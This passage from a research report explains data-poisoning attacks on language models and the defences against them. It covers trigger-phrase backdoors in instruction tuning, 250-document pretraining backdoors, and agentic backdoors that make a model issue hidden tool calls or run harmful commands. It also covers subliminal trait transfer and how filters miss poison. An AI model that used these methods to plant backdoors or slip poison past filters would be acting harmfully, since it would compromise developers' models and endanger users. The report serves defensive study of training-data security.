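Some instruction tasks do have definite answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used tasks of this kind in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They tried to make the model classify negative texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned a chosen phrase, which was "James Bond" in most of the tests. The training data contained roughly 5,000 examples, and they tested the model on 13 tasks that were not in it.

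With 100 mislabelled examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned the phrase, compared with 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples. The rate rose to 71.6% with 200 correctly labelled examples and 77.6% with 400, still below the rate with 100 mislabelled ones.

A simple classifier that adds up a weight for every word helps to explain the difference. If a text contains the phrase n times and the classifier gives it a probability p of being positive, training on the label "positive" increases the phrase's weight in proportion to

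*n(1 − p).*

A glowing review with one mention and p = 0.9 contributes 0.1. A lukewarm review with two mentions and p = 0.5 contributes 1, ten times as much. A hostile review falsely labelled positive might have p = 0.05, so two mentions would contribute 1.9. Requiring correct labels rules out most texts with a very low p, which affect the model most.

Wan and colleagues used the same idea to choose poison, looking for positively labeled texts that mention the phrase often and that a language model rates as negative. They set no perturbation bound, because they selected existing texts and replaced a name in each with the phrase. Many of the candidates had been mislabeled in the original data, and the researchers removed these by hand to keep the attack clean-label.

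They also tested a loss filter, but only against mislabelled examples. Removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss eliminated half the poison. After retraining, the misclassification rate was 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary data was 3% lower. The filter worked best with a model trained for two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it meant discarding 53.2% of the data. Correctly labelled poison would probably be harder for this filter to find, since its loss tends to be lower from the start.

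### Documents that nobody labels

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the attack.

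This differs from the toy models in earlier sections, where every clean point moves the average back towards its correct value. A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so training on it does little to change the model's response to that phrase. Clean text still gives some protection, since further training on it slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

Souly and colleagues began each of the 250 documents with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They did not design the documents to pass filters, and a filter that looks for improbable text should find the gibberish easily. The researchers left filtering to future work, so their result concerns how much poison it takes to affect a model once the poison is in its training data.

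The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) tested fine-tuning attacks meant to make a tool-using model issue a hidden tool call. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, but fewer than 750 examples never produced a backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor through pretraining text that makes an agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, produced success rates of up to 93% in the largest of three models, where success meant that at least one of 32 attempts worked. The rate was lower in the smaller models and depended heavily on the trigger. For one trigger, reducing the poison to 2,500 documents lowered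 the rate from 20% to 1.4%, though that test used a single training run.

These backdoors survived later training on clean data, but the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not. The studies used different behaviours and very different amounts of poison, so they don't show how persistent a backdoor from a few hundred web pages would be.

### Filtering text from the web

Getting 250 documents onto the web is not difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, using the timed edits described at the start of this report. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. The same share of the training text for the largest model in the 250-document study would be about 700 million tokens, roughly 1,700 times as many as the poisoned documents contained.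 A 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that poisoned content can get through realistic procedures for collecting web text.

A filter must therefore catch nearly all the poison. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents and the attacker publishes 10,000. A filter that finds 95% of them leaves 500, which is enough for the attack to work. A filter that finds 98% leaves 200, which may be too few. The voting defences described earlier would also take a lot of compute here. To guarantee a prediction against 250 added documents, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which would require training at least 500 separate language models.

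Missed poisoned documents matter more than false alarms, because developers have so much text. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model came in 1,000-token documents, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would discard 2.6 million clean documents. A developer could probably replace most of them. The loss would be more serious if the filter mainly removed rare languages or unusual formats. Souly and colleagues note that real data contains many harmless anomalies.

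Poison written as ordinary prose would be much harder to find than random tokens. Hu and colleagues argue that such text gives anomaly filters little to detect, although their main experiments don't test a filter. Souly and colleagues describe how Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to respond to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training text. Searching the data for that prompt would not reveal the attack.

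*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) challenges content filtering more directly. The researchers gave one language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists acquired the same preference, even after the researchers filtered out anything that seemed related to it. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters, so it is a greater concern for developers who train on the output of a closely related model than for those who collect web pages written by strangers.
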